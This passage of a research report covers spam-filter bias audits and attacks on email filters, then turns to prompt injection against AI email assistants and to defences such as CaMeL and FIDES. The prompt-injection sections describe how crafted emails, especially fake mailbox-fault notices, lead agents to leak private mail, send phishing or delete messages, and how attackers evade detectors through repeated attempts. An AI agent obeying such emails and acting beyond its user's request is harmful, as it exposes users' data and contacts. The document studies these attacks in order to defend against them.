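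In the untouched accounts, Gmail put 67.6% of Republican emails and 8.2% of Democratic ones in the spam folder. Outlook filtered 95.8% of Democratic emails and 75.4% of Republican ones. Yahoo also filtered more Democratic mail, by 14.2 percentage points. The age, ethnicity and gender that the researchers had assigned to the accounts made no difference.

Whether these were false positives depends on the definition of spam. The emails were solicited, because the accounts had subscribed to them. But Google defines spam as mail that the user does not want, and an account that never opens anything gives the filter little evidence that fundraising appeals are wanted. The audit covered only bulk political mail, so it cannot show how often the filters blocked ordinary correspondence. It also did not measure how much real spam the filters caught, so it gives neither precision nor recall for the filters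 as a whole.

Iqbal and colleagues then tested whether differences in how the parties wrote their emails explained the gaps in filtering. They used propensity score matching, which pairs each item in one group with a similar item in the other. One comparison matched emails on features such as length, number of links and use of capital letters, and six others matched them on subject matter. The gaps mostly stayed close to those in the full data. Gmail's gap narrowed in two of the subject groups but remained above 40 percentage points. The researchers concluded that the sender's political affiliation appears to play some role.

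The matching does not strongly support that conclusion, because it can remove only the differences that the researchers measured. They had no data on each campaign's reputation as a sender, such as how many recipients complained or how many addresses on its list were out of date. They chose not to match on the sending server because over 80% of each side's mail went through a few large marketing companies, which they thought a filter was unlikely to penalise. But two campaigns that use the same company can have very different mailing lists. Gmail also filtered a larger share of each party's mail in weeks when that party sent more, which is consistent with a filter that reacts to how campaigns send mail.

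The researchers had no reason to believe the companies had acted deliberately, and suggested that the filters might have learned from voters who marked campaign emails as spam.

They used the remaining 12 accounts on each service to study the effect of user behaviour. On four they read every email. On another four they repeatedly moved everything from the inbox to the spam folder, and on the last four they moved everything from the spam folder to the inbox. Reading made almost no difference on any service. Gmail responded strongly to the other two actions:

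| What the account holder did | Democratic emails Gmail marked as spam | Republican emails Gmail marked as spam |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| Moved inbox emails to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% |
| Moved spam emails to the inbox | 0% | 5.3% |

Outlook's filtering changed little when users moved emails out of the spam folder. The share it marked as spam fell by 5 percentage points for Democratic emails and 8.3 for Republican ones. Each result comes from only four accounts, so the contrast between the services matters more than the exact figures.

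Gmail's gap nearly disappeared only when the user opened the spam folder and kept correcting the filter. A shared mailbox whose spam folder staff never check is more like the untouched accounts. Organisations do depend on these filters. The FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* of a complaint about the audit records Google as having more than five million paying businesses that use Gmail at work. The audit's percentages do not apply to them, because it used new accounts with no history of correspondence.

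### The dispute over Gmail

The audit became public in March 2022 and soon led to a political dispute, mostly about Gmail. Axios' *Gmail filters more likely to weed out GOP emails* (2022) reported that Yahoo and Outlook had disproportionately flagged Democratic emails, but the formal complaints that followed came from Republicans and were about Google.

Google's defence was that it applies one algorithm to all senders, and MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive RNC Suit Against Google Over Spam Filters* quotes its argument that this includes the Democratic National Committee. The defence is compatible with the researchers' findings, because a filter that applies one rule to everybody can still block one party's mail more often if that party's mailing lists or habits trigger the rule more often. The audit measured outcomes, so it did not test the charge about intentions that Google was answering.

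The Republican National Committee and two other Republican committees complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, that Google's filtering amounted to an illegal contribution to the Democrats. According to the FEC's *MUR #7991*, the commissioners voted 6–0 that there was no reason to believe this. The FEC's *First General Counsel's Report* had recommended that result because Google credibly claimed to run the filter on a politically neutral basis and for a commercial purpose. The commission reasoned, in a passage quoted in Techdirt's *As Expected, FEC Easily Tosses Out GOP's Whiny Complaint*, that even a sound finding of unequal impact would not settle the matter, because whether a service counts as a contribution depends on its purpose, so the commission did not need to decide how accurate the filter was.

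The RNC also sued Google in October 2022, alleging that Gmail had diverted its emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September of that year. A federal court in California dismissed the case, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal in January 2026 (*Republican National Committee v. Google Inc*, 2026). The judges reasoned that Gmail's filtering is a service to Gmail's users, and the RNC was not one of them. They added that a duty of care towards senders could discourage useful spam filtering. The decision is not a precedent, and the courts dismissed the claims on legal grounds before any trial, so nobody tested the allegations against Google's records.

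Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* (2026) supports the outcome and notes that the researchers had criticised the RNC's reading of their audit. According to the post, the evidence of partisan bias was never credible, and Republican emails probably just looked more like spam.

Complaints had resumed by August 2025, when the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, warned Google's parent company that partisan filtering could be an unfair or deceptive practice. His warning, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail* (Ferguson, 2025), relied on press reports and public comments and included no measurements of his own. According to TechRadar's *The FTC thinks Gmail is discriminating with "partisan" spam filters*, Google replied that its filters apply equally regardless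 of political ideology.

Some evidence about sender reputation, which the 2022 audit lacked, appeared the following month. Krebs on Security (2025) interviewed companies that run spamtraps, email addresses set up to catch unsolicited mail. Nobody uses these addresses to subscribe to anything, so a sender who reaches many of them has probably bought or harvested addresses. The Estonian company Koli-Lõks found that emails from WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, hit its traps far more often than those from ActBlue, its Democratic counterpart. The head of SURBL, a widely used blocklist, reported the same pattern and insisted that the content of the emails was irrelevant.

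These companies were defending their own trade, and their 2025 data cannot explain what Gmail did in 2020. But they describe a plausible way for a filter with no political rule to produce a political difference. They also show how subscribers can lose mail they asked for. If a campaign buys a list of addresses and its reputation falls, the filter may start treating its emails to everyone as spam.

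The Blaze's *Republican emails went to spam. Google denies it was political bias* (2026), an opinion article, describes a study by researchers at the Universities of Iowa and Alabama. The study estimated that Republicans lost $117 million in donations during two periods in 2025 when Gmail diverted campaign emails, and found that delivery returned to normal after Google stopped using SURBL's list that September. Google disputes the method. The article, which is sympathetic to the Republicans, concedes that the study does not establish political bias. If the finding about SURBL is right, one small company's listing decision affected what a very large number of Gmail users received.

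Google has since changed its treatment of political senders. It first ran a pilot programme for them from September 2022 to January 2023 (Google, *Gmail Verified Sender Program Pilot technical implementation*). Greenwood (2026), in *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*, reported that a permanent version would begin on 8 September 2026. Campaigns must register with an election authority and pass identity and background checks. They break the rules if users mark more than 0.3% of their emails as spam over 14 days. A Democratic strategist told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the programme would lead to a flood of unwanted political mail.

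Greenwood's title describes the programme as a way around the filters. Cocito (2026), in *Gmail Verified Sender Program*, written for clients of a company that sends campaign emails, warns that it neither bypasses the filters nor guarantees a place in the inbox. He says verification gives Gmail clearer information about a sender, but Gmail still judges the sender's reputation.

The 0.3% spam rate limit restrains senders but provides almost no information about wrongly blocked mail. Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* defines the spam rate as the percentage of a sender's messages that recipients mark as spam by hand. A campaign that sends 100,000 emails would reach the limit at 300 complaints. If Gmail put 20,000 of those emails in the spam folders of people who had asked for them, the spam rate would not rise and might fall, because few people would see those emails and complain.

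## Experiments on manipulating AI email assistants and detecting the attempt

The records of systems in use seldom show how often senders manipulate the systems, because nobody knows which messages were attacks. In an experiment, researchers write or collect the attacks themselves, so they can count how many succeed and how many a detector catches.

### Attacks on spam filters

*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) measured how many innocent words a spammer has to add to get half of the blocked messages delivered. Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. One was a naive Bayes filter, which scores each word separately. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which adjusts all the word scores together to separate the two kinds of mail.

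Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers already used them. Words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. With a well-chosen source of such words, 112 words were enough against a naive Bayes filter and 149 against a maximum entropy filter. A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones arrived needed far fewer. After 3,000 to 4,300 tests, 59 words were enough against naive Bayes and 20 against maximum entropy. After more than 60,000 tests, those numbers fell to 29 and 9.

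On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other filter. But it gave a few words very large scores, so a spammer who found those words could beat it more easily. An organisation that compared the two filters only on ordinary mail would have chosen the one more vulnerable to this attack.

Retraining was the only defence Lowd and Meek found effective. When the attacks added up to 100 words to each message, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63% to 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less. After retraining on examples of the disguised spam, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attacks. However, the spammer in this test could not look for new words after the retraining, and in practice the defence works only if the filter learns faster than the spammer.

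Retraining also gives outsiders some influence over the filter, because they send part of the mail it learns from. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues used this influence to make a filter block legitimate mail. They targeted SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. The attacker sends spam full of ordinary words. The filter correctly learns that these messages are spam, but also learns to treat their ordinary words as signs of spam.

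The researchers added 101 attack emails to 10,000 training messages, so that attack emails made up 1% of the total. The filter then misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Each attack email contained up to about 100,000 different words. When attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they held more than six times as much text as all the others together, so an administrator who checked message sizes could have noticed them.

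A more selective version of the attack targets one future message. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who tries to stop a rival's bid from reaching a client by sending the client spam containing words that the bid is likely to use. They tested this on 20 legitimate messages, using 300 attack emails and a mailbox of 5,000 messages. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target message, the filter classified 60% of the targets as spam or "unsure". Messages with legal effect, such as court orders and formal notices, may be especially vulnerable because they reuse standard phrases that an attacker can look up.

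The researchers also tested a defence that measures how each new message affects the filter's accuracy and excludes from training any that seriously reduce it. It caught every email in the indiscriminate attack and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the selective attack because the damage appears only when the target message arrives. A large email service that trains on many customers' mail is presumably harder to poison than one organisation's filter, because a single attacker supplies a smaller share of the training data.

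### A contest to hijack an email assistant

An attacker can manipulate a language-model assistant without influencing its training, because the model may follow an instruction in the email it is processing. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest to manipulate a simulated assistant in this way. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants submitted 461,640 emails, of which 208,095 were distinct.

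Each participant wrote one email at a time to a fictional user, who then made a fixed request to the assistant, such as for a summary of recent mail. The assistant had a tool for sending email, and the participant won if the assistant used it to send a specified text to a specified address, which the user had not asked for. Participants could not see the assistant's answer, but the contest website showed them how far each attempt had got, for example that it had escaped detection without triggering the tool.

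The contest had four levels:

- **Level 1:** The user asked for a summary of two emails, one of them the attacker's.
- **Level 2:** The user asked for a summary of ten emails, with the attacker's in the middle.
- **Level 3:** The user asked about a project, so the attacker's email also had to be relevant enough for the assistant's search to retrieve it.
- **Level 4:** The assistant again had to retrieve the email, and the attacker had to make it find a profit forecast in another message and send that out.

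The organisers tested five defences. A text classifier from Microsoft looked for the wording of an attack. A second language model, the "judge", was told to flag emails that contained an injection. TaskTracker compared a model's internal activity before and after the model processed the emails, to look for signs that its task had changed. Spotlighting marked the text of the emails so that the model could distinguish it from the user's request. The fifth defence combined the other four.

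In the first phase the assistant ran on Phi-3 or GPT-4o-mini, two small models of the time. Fewer than 1% of the 370,724 submissions succeeded. About 180,000 escaped detection, but only 7,200 of those triggered the tool, and 3,000 of these made the assistant send the right text to the right address.

That rate overstates the assistant's safety, because participants kept revising their emails and some submissions were only meant to probe the defences. At level 4 with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that tried to get past the text classifier eventually did. For the judge the figure was 32%, and for all the defences combined it was 17%. Across the levels, successful teams had made an average of 89 failed attempts against the classifier and 506 against the judge, though the numbers varied widely.

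A program can easily send 500 emails, but a real attacker would not normally receive feedback on each stage of the attack, and an organisation might notice hundreds of strange messages from one source.

The organisers strengthened the defences for the second phase, and no attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini when all of them were switched on. They had changed the classifier, the judge's instructions, the assistant's own instructions and several other things at once, so they could not determine which change helped. The second phase also received only a quarter as many submissions as the first.

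### Why ordinary-looking emails succeed

Many successful emails contained no obvious attack language. One read like a note from a stressed colleague who needed a small favour before the boss lost patience. GPT-4o-mini generally did not follow blunt orders, so participants had to make the action look like part of the user's task. Phi-3 was vulnerable to both disguised and direct instructions.

Business email is full of requests to forward a report, confirm a booking or pay an invoice, and the bank customer's complaint ends with "Please return the money." Whether such a request is an attack depends on whether the sender is addressing the user or the assistant, and on whether the user wanted the assistant to act on it. A text classifier cannot determine this from the wording alone, so it must either flag a large share of genuine mail or miss attacks written as requests. Abdelnabi and colleagues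 therefore recommend detectors that take the user's task into account.

An attacker who tones an email down to get it past a detector also makes the assistant less likely to act on it. In the first phase, 19% of the emails that a detector caught had triggered the tool, compared with 4% of those that escaped detection.

### Detectors and the mail they block

After the contest, the organisers ran the detectors on all submissions that had triggered the tool, 25,323 from the first phase and 3,688 from the second. They also measured false positives on 1,000 real emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001.

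| Detector | Recall, first-phase attacks | Recall, second-phase attacks | False positives on Enron mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier (two versions) | 60–68% | 43–49% | 0% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 76% | 90% | 4.0% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 88% | 99.8% | 5.7% |
| Language-model judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 5.0% |
| Flagged by any detector | 99.8% | not reported | 10.0% |

The judge caught nearly every attack, but it also flagged one genuine email in 20. In an earlier test, it had flagged none of the organisers' short synthetic emails. An organisation that tested it only on those synthetic emails would have expected to lose no mail. The Department for Work and Pensions' letter scanner similarly handled its synthetic letters "without failure".

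Suppose an organisation receives 30,000 legitimate emails a month, about as many as the Foreign Office mailbox described earlier. A detector with a 5% false positive rate flags 1,500 of them, and all the detectors combined flag 3,000. If the organisation deletes or ignores flagged mail, its defence against manipulation makes it miss these legitimate messages.

If 100 attacks also arrive each month, the judge catches about 99 of them, but only 6% of its alarms are genuine. The newer text classifier catches 68. It made no errors on the 1,000 Enron emails, but a sample of that size is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.3%, or 90 emails a month. The judge therefore stops 31 more attacks than the classifier but holds back at least 1,400 more legitimate emails, or at least 45 for each additional attack stopped. That may be worthwhile for an agent that can make payments, but probably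 not for a system that only sorts mail.

The organisation can reduce the harm by sending flagged emails to an employee instead of the assistant. The bank customer's complaint would then arrive, though later than without the detector. At two minutes each, reviewing 1,500 false alarms would take 50 hours a month.

The Enron emails are more than 20 years old and come from one company, so the rate would be different at a bank or ministry today. The organisers consider the 10% rate too high for practical use without further adjustment.

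Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, tried to make detection less resource-intensive. Their method converts a message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding) and measures how far this embedding is from that of a clean version of the same message. On data from the contest, recall ranged from 82% to 95%, depending on the underlying model, and the reported false positive rate ranged from 1.7% to 5.5%.

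These results are hard to apply to an inbox. The test used matched pairs of messages, but an organisation that receives a suspicious email has no clean version to compare it with. Half of the test pairs contained an attack, so precision was far higher than it would be in a mailbox where attacks are rare. The published figures for the Mistral model are also slightly inconsistent. The reported accuracy implies that the detector flagged about 3.3% of the clean pairs, but the stated rate is 2.3%. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could write messages specifically to get past their detector.

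### Attacks on email agents that people can install

A contest with a simulated assistant does not show how real products behave. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) attacked working email agents, and they used newer models in a 2026 revision. They set up their own mailboxes with invented private data, so no real user was affected.

The researchers began with a controlled experiment on four software frameworks that developers use to build email agents. A language model wrote 120 attack emails with four kinds of goal: to steal private mail, send phishing messages to the user's contacts, give the user false information, or fill the mailbox with junk drafts and delete messages. They tried each email on all four frameworks, making 480 attempts with six underlying models.

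The attacks succeeded in 353 attempts, or 73.5%. The rate was lowest with Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 57.5%, and highest with DeepSeek-V3.2, at 85%. Older techniques that tell the agent to do something else succeeded in only 5% to 8% of attempts. The best of three methods that automatically refine an attack reached 33%.

The successful emails imitated technical notices from the mail system. Each one reported a fault in the mailbox and presented the action the attacker wanted as the repair. Mail systems do report problems by email, such as failed deliveries, and an agent that cannot independently check the mailbox may treat a false notice as true and carry out the "repair" as a step towards finishing the user's task. A false repair appears to serve the user, whereas an attacker who openly orders the agent to forward private mail has to overcome both the user's request and the model's safety training.

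Wu and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the attack. The success rate fell to 23% without the invented fault, and to 40% without the argument connecting the fault to the repair. Emails written in the style of a mail administrator, but without the same structure, succeeded only 22.5% of the time, so an official tone was not enough.

The researchers also examined the models' written reasoning in all 353 successful attempts and found that it always presented the fault as real and the attacker's goal as the way to fix it. This is weaker evidence, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its action, and the reviewers were looking for a pattern they had already defined.

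The researchers then tested 63 applications from GitHub and Hugging Face, two websites where developers share software and models. They tried to make each application find a private email and send it to the attacker, and kept trying until an attack worked. All 63 applications eventually sent the email with each of the six models, after an average of 1.84 attempts. About 54% of individual attempts succeeded. The attacks also worked with all ten email services that the researchers tried.

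Six of the 63 applications require the user to confirm sensitive operations, so it is unclear how they could have sent out private mail unless the person running the test approved it. Programs from GitHub and Hugging Face may also be less protected than the assistants that large companies build into their mail software. The experiment is good evidence about agents that an organisation might assemble from public components, but weaker evidence about other agents.

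Detection did little to stop these attacks. Four popular spam and phishing classifiers flagged between 5% and 9% of the 120 emails, probably because they were trained to detect suspicious links and requests for passwords. General warnings in the agent's instructions and detectors based on language models left the attacks' success rate at about 70% or higher. Instructing the agent to distrust unsupported claims about the state of the mailbox lowered it to about 61%.

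The contest's judge had caught over 96% of attacks, but it was a different detector tested on different emails. A detector that examines only the text of a fault notice cannot establish whether the fault exists. Checking the claim against the mail server's records and limiting the agent's actions together stopped all 480 attempts. Wu and colleagues contacted 67 suppliers, of which 22 acknowledged the risk.

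### How well newer models resist

Newer models resist prompt injection better, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from their contest on models that the contest had not included. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini, 22.8% against GPT-5 and 32% against SecAlign, a model that Meta had trained specifically to resist prompt injection.

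In earlier tests, attacks had succeeded less than 5% of the time against SecAlign and at most 0.2% of the time against GPT-5. Those tests used a few attack templates, whereas the contest emails came from hundreds of people who kept revising them. The organisers also had a language model write 500 new attacks based on the contest's techniques. Of these, 18% succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% against GPT-5.2. Nobody revised the attacks that failed, so a determined attacker could expect a higher success rate.

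Developers publish their own measurements in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, includes results from a test by the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces the figures for an attacker who has 15 attempts:

| Model | Developer | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
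|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on a single attempt. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents using the model failed in all 129 test scenarios. This is a large improvement on the recent past, though a true success rate of about 2% could still produce no successes in 129 scenarios.

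The table is more useful than figures from separate cards because it compares models on the same test. But one of the competing developers published it, and the results may not carry over to other tasks. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

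The number of attempts matters just as much. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be higher, at 38% for ten and over 99% for a hundred. Attempts probably tend to fail together because some situations are harder to attack than others. The fall from 63% for Opus 4.5 to 2.0% for Opus 5 does not measure progress, because the attacker had 100 attempts against Opus 4.5 and 15 against Opus 5, and the attacks may have differed.

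Cards from different developers are even harder to compare. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to other services, and gave a robustness score in which higher is better. Anthropic reported attack success rates for several uses of its models, with and without safeguards. Against its browser agent running on Opus 4.8, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. An organisation that builds its own email assistant on a supplier's model should therefore find out whether the model comes with the safeguards.

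Comparable figures for email are scarce. Wizwand's leaderboard *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Email* lists attack success rates from May 2026 ranging from 2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 20% for GPT-5.3-Codex. With 50 tests per model, these rates correspond to one and ten successful attacks, so they support only a rough ranking.

In September 2026, OpenAI added a caution to the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. Likewise, a low attack success rate in one setting does not establish that a model will resist attacks in others. A deployer also needs to know the false positive rate of any safeguards on its own mail.

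## Experiments on limiting what a manipulated assistant can do

Even the most resistant models in the previous section sometimes obeyed a malicious message. Other defences limit the harm an assistant can do when this happens. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) aim to ensure that once an assistant has read text from an untrusted source, that text cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects.

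The general principle is least privilege, or giving a program only the access its task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. The access an email assistant needs also changes from one request to the next. It needs permission to send mail when an employee asks it to send something, but not when she asks for a summary.

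### Separating planning from reading

CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, divides the work between two language models. One plans the task and never sees the emails, while the other reads the emails and has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts fit together. Suppose an employee of the bank asks the assistant to summarise today's emails about card disputes and send the summary to the disputes team.

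1. The planning model receives her request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, has the second model summarise them, and sends the result to the disputes team.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the emails and stores them without showing them to the planning model.
3. The second model reads the emails and returns a summary.
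4. The interpreter labels the summary with its sources and the people who may read it. Before sending it, the interpreter applies a policy that compares these labels with the recipient and allows or refuses the action.

Suppose one of the emails comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to send the bank's customer list to an outside address. The second model may try to follow the instruction, but it can't fetch the list or send anything. The planning model never reads the email, so it doesn't add a step to the program. The attacker can still change the summary, which goes to the disputes team as planned.

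Separating the models is not enough if the email supplies part of the action. For example, an employee might ask the assistant to send an account statement to the address a customer gives in her email. The planning model must leave the address for the second model to fill in, so a malicious email could supply the attacker's address. The policy prevents this if the statement's label lists who may read it and the attacker is not on the list. The policy also stops the statement from reaching a genuine customer who has just changed her address.

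Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call CaMeL's basic guarantee "control-flow integrity", meaning that only the user's request and other trusted information determine which sequences of actions are possible. An email can affect which branch of the plan the interpreter follows, but it cannot add a branch. If the plan is to open a case when an email disputes a payment and otherwise to file the email, an attacker can influence only which of the two happens. The guarantee holds however persuasive the email is, provided that the software is correct and the request is trustworthy. Preventing data from being sent to the wrong place also depends on a suitable policy.

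### CaMeL's results and its cost

AgentDojo is a widely used set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, with attacks planted in the data the assistant reads. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all of these attacks while maintaining comparable task performance.

Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped design the system, tested CaMeL with newer models on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work. They ran 949 combinations of task and attack on each of five models. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The rate fell most for GPT-4.1, from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though the researchers warn that stronger attacks might succeed against it.

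All the remaining successful attacks occurred when one agent passed work to another. The first agent copied text from an untrusted source into its request, and the second treated the whole request as trusted. A bank could create the same weakness by connecting a protected mail reader to a protected payments agent. When the researchers made the agents pass instructions and data separately, no attack succeeded.

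On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. This is partly because the planning model has to write its program before it receives any data, so the data's format has to be known in advance.

These tests used no policies on where data could go, so they measured only the effect of separating planning from reading. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) added such policies and used attacks that are harder to stop. In each of its 90 cases, the attacker tampers with the user's task instead of adding a new one. In one case, the user asks the assistant to settle a dispute over damaged goods. The platform's order record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives the amount as $1,074.99. The assistant is supposed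 to issue a refund, so a rule about which tools it may use does not stop it from refunding the wrong amount.

The researchers compared seven defences on five models. The table gives the average results for five of them:

| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Repeat the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| Remove suspected injections (part of DRIFT) | 6.6% | 98.0% |
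| Restrict tools and their inputs (Progent) | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| Require supporting evidence for each action (ARGUS) | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| CaMeL with data policies | 1.3% | 13.3% |

With CaMeL, only 1.3% of attacks succeeded, but the assistant completed fewer than one in seven ordinary tasks. The 1.3% overstates CaMeL's safety, because an assistant that does very little will also do little harm. In the runs with attacks, CaMeL allowed about one successful attack for every 11 tasks it completed, compared with one for every five without a defence. By that measure it was about twice as safe, although the attack success rates alone suggest a factor of 13.

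Zhang and colleagues wrote the policies themselves. The policies required important values, such as an amount or a recipient, to come from fields the researchers had marked as trusted. Other policies might block fewer legitimate tasks, so the 13.3% figure applies to this configuration rather than to the design in general. But a deployer would also have to write policies and face the same choice between strict rules that block ordinary work and loose ones that let attacks through.

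*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a smaller test. The test used 40 AgentDojo office tasks on which GPT-5.6-Luna had resisted every original attack, and added new attacks that altered only the content of an expected action or answer. Seven of the 40 new attacks succeeded without a defence. With CaMeL, one succeeded and 11 of the 40 tasks were completed. With a defence that uses a language model to remove suspected instructions, three succeeded and 36 tasks were completed. Chance could easily explain the difference in successful attacks between the two defences, but not the difference in completed tasks.

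A control's design also has to suit the tools the agent uses. *INFUSE* (2026) tested agents that type free-form commands into a computer and found that a control modelled on CaMeL barely changed the attack success rate. The researchers claim this result only for their own adaptation of CaMeL.

### Information-flow control

CaMeL's labels come from an older technique called information-flow control, which tracks data as a program copies and combines it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system built around the same technique. FIDES gives each piece of data one label for whether its source is trusted and another for who may read it. If the assistant combines trusted and untrusted text, the result is labelled untrusted. If it combines two confidential documents, only people allowed to read both may read the result.

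The simplest use of these labels is to block important actions once the assistant has read anything untrusted. After opening a stranger's email, the assistant could no longer send a message or change a calendar. FIDES avoids much of this restriction by storing untrusted text outside the planning model's input and having a second model without tools process it, as in CaMeL.

The design also lets the planning model see a restricted answer from the second model. Suppose a user asks the assistant to create an event if any of her three latest emails contains a meeting request. The second model returns only yes or no, and the planning model decides what to do next. An attacker can make the answer wrong but cannot fit new instructions into it. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of the version they tested because few AgentDojo tasks needed it.

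With GPT-4o as the underlying model, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected assistant, 21 against FIDES without policy checks, and none against FIDES with them. These counts exclude a few cases that AgentDojo scored as successful but the researchers judged harmless. The next table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks that each system completed without an attack:

| Type of task | Unprotected assistant | Same assistant with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
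|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four types, FIDES had a completion rate 8 percentage points higher than the ordinary assistant with policy checks. The advantage grew to 16 points with o1, a stronger reasoning model that handled the hidden data better. Both models are now old, so the protection may reduce task completion less with current ones.

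Many of the banking tasks failed because the policy is meant to block them. Some ask the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. A genuine bill and a fraudulent one both contain a payment request from an outside source, so a rule based on the source blocks both.

The perfect security result was also partly due to how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A real deployer does not know which fields attackers will use. Marking too few as untrusted can let an attack through, while marking too many will make the assistant refuse more ordinary work.

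### Design patterns and the Rule of Two

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues place CaMeL among six design patterns, all of which make an assistant less flexible to make it safer. They reason through ten applications, including an email assistant and a customer service chatbot, to work out what an attacker could still do under each design.

One of the patterns is particularly well suited to sorting messages. A separate model call reads each document and returns an answer from a fixed set, and ordinary software or another model then combines the answers. In the paper's example, an assistant searches a folder for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A malicious file can cause the system to misclassify it as an invoice, but it cannot affect how the system classifies the other files. A bank that sorted its mail this way could prevent an attacker's email from lowering the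 priority of the customer's complaint about the $480 payment. If one model read the whole day's mail together, the attacker's email could affect all of it.

Chatbots need a different defence, because CaMeL treats the user's request as trustworthy and a chatbot's user may be the attacker. The safest pattern lets the model choose only from a fixed list of actions, such as showing the customer her last order. Another pattern removes the customer's words before the model writes its reply. If a customer asks for a quote on a car and adds an instruction to give a large discount, the chatbot would search a database and present the result without passing the instruction to the model that writes the reply. Both patterns make it harder for the chatbot to handle an unusual complaint.

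Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test for deployers. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An assistant that reads mail from the public has the first property. To investigate the $480 payment, it also needs access to the customer's account record, which gives it the second. Under the rule, it may then send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has approved the draft. A bank could instead let the assistant answer strangers freely but give it no access to accounts, in which case it could offer only general advice.

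The rule is easy to apply and exposes dangerous combinations at the design stage. However, Meta reports no tests of it and acknowledges that it does not cover less severe results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an answer. Such an error can be severe for a customer with a legal deadline.

### What a message can still change

None of these designs can generally check whether a summary is true. Costa and colleagues note that an email could make the second model return an empty summary, which FIDES would then deliver as planned. *The Devil is in the Context* gives the example of a $500 invoice that makes an assistant report a total of $50. The assistant has carried out the requested action and sent nothing to the wrong person, so an ordinary access policy has nothing to block.

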